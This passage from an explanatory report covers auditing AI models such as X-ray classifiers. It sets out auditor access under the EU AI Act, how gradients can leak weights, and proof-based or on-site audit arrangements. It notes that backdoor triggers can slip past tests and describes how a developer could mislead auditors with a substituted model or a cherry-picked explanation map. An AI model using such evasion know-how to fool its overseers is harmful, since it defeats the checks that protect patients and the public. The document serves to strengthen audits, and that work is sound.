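| Does the model miss more cases of pneumonia in women than in men? | Queries, with correctly labelled X-rays |
| Does a hospital tag change the diagnosis? | Queries, with the tag added and removed |
| Do the training images under-represent a group? | Training data |
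| Can further training bring back a dangerous ability? | Fine-tuning |
| Does an unknown trigger change the answer? | Weights and activations, with no guarantee of success |

Auditors need good enough black-box access to run the first two tests. An auditor who receives only labels, or can send only a few hundred images a day, could miss a difference that they would detect with a better interface. Casper and colleagues recommend that audit reports state what access and methods the auditors had. This information matters because finding no problem in 200 queries is much weaker evidence than finding none in 200,000.

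### What EU law lets assessors demand

The EU's AI Act classes some products, such as many medical devices, and some uses, such as biometric identification, as high-risk. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess certain high-risk systems before they go on sale.

Under *Annex VII* in the European Commission's online text of the Act, a notified body can examine the training, validation and test data as far as its task requires. It can ask the provider for further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can obtain the trained model and its parameters only if it gives reasons for the request and has already exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient.

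This order suits faults that appear in the data or in ordinary tests, but not backdoors. If no test image contains the trigger, the model may pass every test, and the notified body will struggle to argue that its other methods were insufficient.

Many high-risk systems will never be assessed by a notified body, the outside assessor under the Act. *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, explains that providers assess their own systems for most uses on the Act's list of sensitive uses, with biometrics as the main exception. The 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets makers of regulated products avoid an outside assessment if the law for that product allows it and they have applied recognised standards that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

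Once a high-risk system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can inspect its documentation and data. *Article 74* in the European Commission's consolidated text also lets them demand source code, but only if they need it to assess the system and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The article doesn't mention parameters, the values a neural network learns in training. An authority couldn't run Grad-CAM with only the code, which describes the network's calculation but doesn't contain those values.

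The Commission has wider powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. *Article 92* in the European Commission's text allows its AI Office to evaluate them through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access may be fined. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that access may include the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and may require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

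Evaluators with the weights could compute any gradient. But the models in question are mostly transformers, for which Grad-CAM has no standard form. The method is better suited to CNNs that read X-rays, but an assessor can get those models' parameters only as a last resort.

The 2026 amendment also delayed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An auditor who wants to examine an X-ray classifier today therefore can't rely on these duties.

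*High-risk AI transparency* (2025) notes that oversight bodies gain access under a duty of confidentiality. None of the provisions above gives a journalist or academic the right to inspect a model on their own initiative. But Cen and Alur point out that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, grants researchers special access to some data and systems.

### Access without handing over the weights

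Developers often refuse white-box access because they fear that someone will copy the model or learn how they built it. Several arrangements would let an auditor use the model's internals without receiving a copy of the weights.

| Arrangement | What the auditor must trust | What may leak |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the developer's premises | That the model on site is the one customers use | Methods and plans that the auditor sees and remembers |
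| Gradients through an interface | That the server runs the deployed model and returns its real gradients | Weights that users can work out from the gradients |
| Explanations with a proof | That the proven model is the deployed one, and that the proof system is sound | Whatever the maps reveal, and perhaps the architecture |

Casper and colleagues compare on-site audits of AI developers to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites, for which the agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. On-site auditors can run almost any test, but travel and supervision cost money. Auditors may also learn trade secrets in ways that computer security cannot prevent. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk of leaking secrets, because developers regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

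An auditor on site can check whether the model is the one in the public product by sending both the same images and comparing the answers. But if the developer can remove evidence from the auditor's report, as Anthropic did with METR's, readers must trust the auditor's judgement about material they can't see.

### Gradients through an interface

A developer could instead keep the model on its own servers and run the auditor's calculations there. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor gets full access to a mock model and mock data, writes tests for them, and submits those to run on the real model. For Grad-CAM, the auditor would send an image, a class and a choice of layer, and receive the activations and gradients.

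Anyone who receives a model's gradients can sometimes work out some of its weights. In a CNN with the final layers that CAM requires, the gradient of a class score at each cell of a last-layer feature map is that map's weight for the class divided by the number of cells in the map. ResNet50 has 2,048 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, so one request reveals 2,048 weights. One request for each of 1,000 classes reveals all 2,048,000 weights in the final classifier layer, or about 8% of the network's parameters.

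Earlier layers are harder to recover, but Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used such information to reconstruct other parts of a model. Even log-probabilities can reveal the size of a language model's internal layers. Casper and colleagues conclude that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security, because sharing a small subset of the weights may be harmless and the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the rest. They suggest a process in which developers can object to particular requests and someone else decides.

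The server could return only the finished heat map. For ResNet50 that is 49 numbers, which reveal much less than the full gradient. But the auditor wouldn't see the evidence against the class, because ReLU removes it, and couldn't calculate a different kind of map from the same values.

An auditor can check an input gradient against the public product if the product returns precise scores. Suppose the gradient predicts that adding a faint pattern to an image will raise the score by 0.02. The auditor submits the image with and without the pattern. If the score rises by only 0.002, and the result is similar with even fainter patterns, the gradient is wrong or comes from a different model. A Grad-CAM map can't be checked this way, because networks with identical outputs can have different maps.

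### Explanations with a proof

Cryptography could replace some of this trust. The developer would publish a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor would choose an image, a class and a layer. The developer would then compute the Grad-CAM map and send it with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produce it. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the weights.

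The auditor should make these choices, and only after the commitment. Otherwise the developer could pick the most reassuring of a transformer's many possible Grad-CAM maps and truthfully prove that the model produced it.

Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs an agreed program and signs a record of what it ran. The auditor then relies on the chip's maker as well as the program. Charnock and colleagues say enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could allow deeper access without exposing sensitive information, but both probably need to become more efficient and easier to operate before developers can use them reliably at scale. Enclaves, for example, still require all the parties to be online at the same time.

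A proof of the calculation doesn't establish that customers receive answers from the committed model. The developer could attach a similar proof to each answer the product gives, but this would take more computation. Comparing the committed model's answers with the product's on images the auditor chooses would take less, although the two might still differ on other images.

The proof also doesn't make the map faithful. A developer could commit to a network with mirrored feature maps and correctly prove that the map came from Grad-CAM, even though it highlights the wrong side of a photograph. The auditor can catch this without a proof or access to the weights by covering each side in turn and querying the model.
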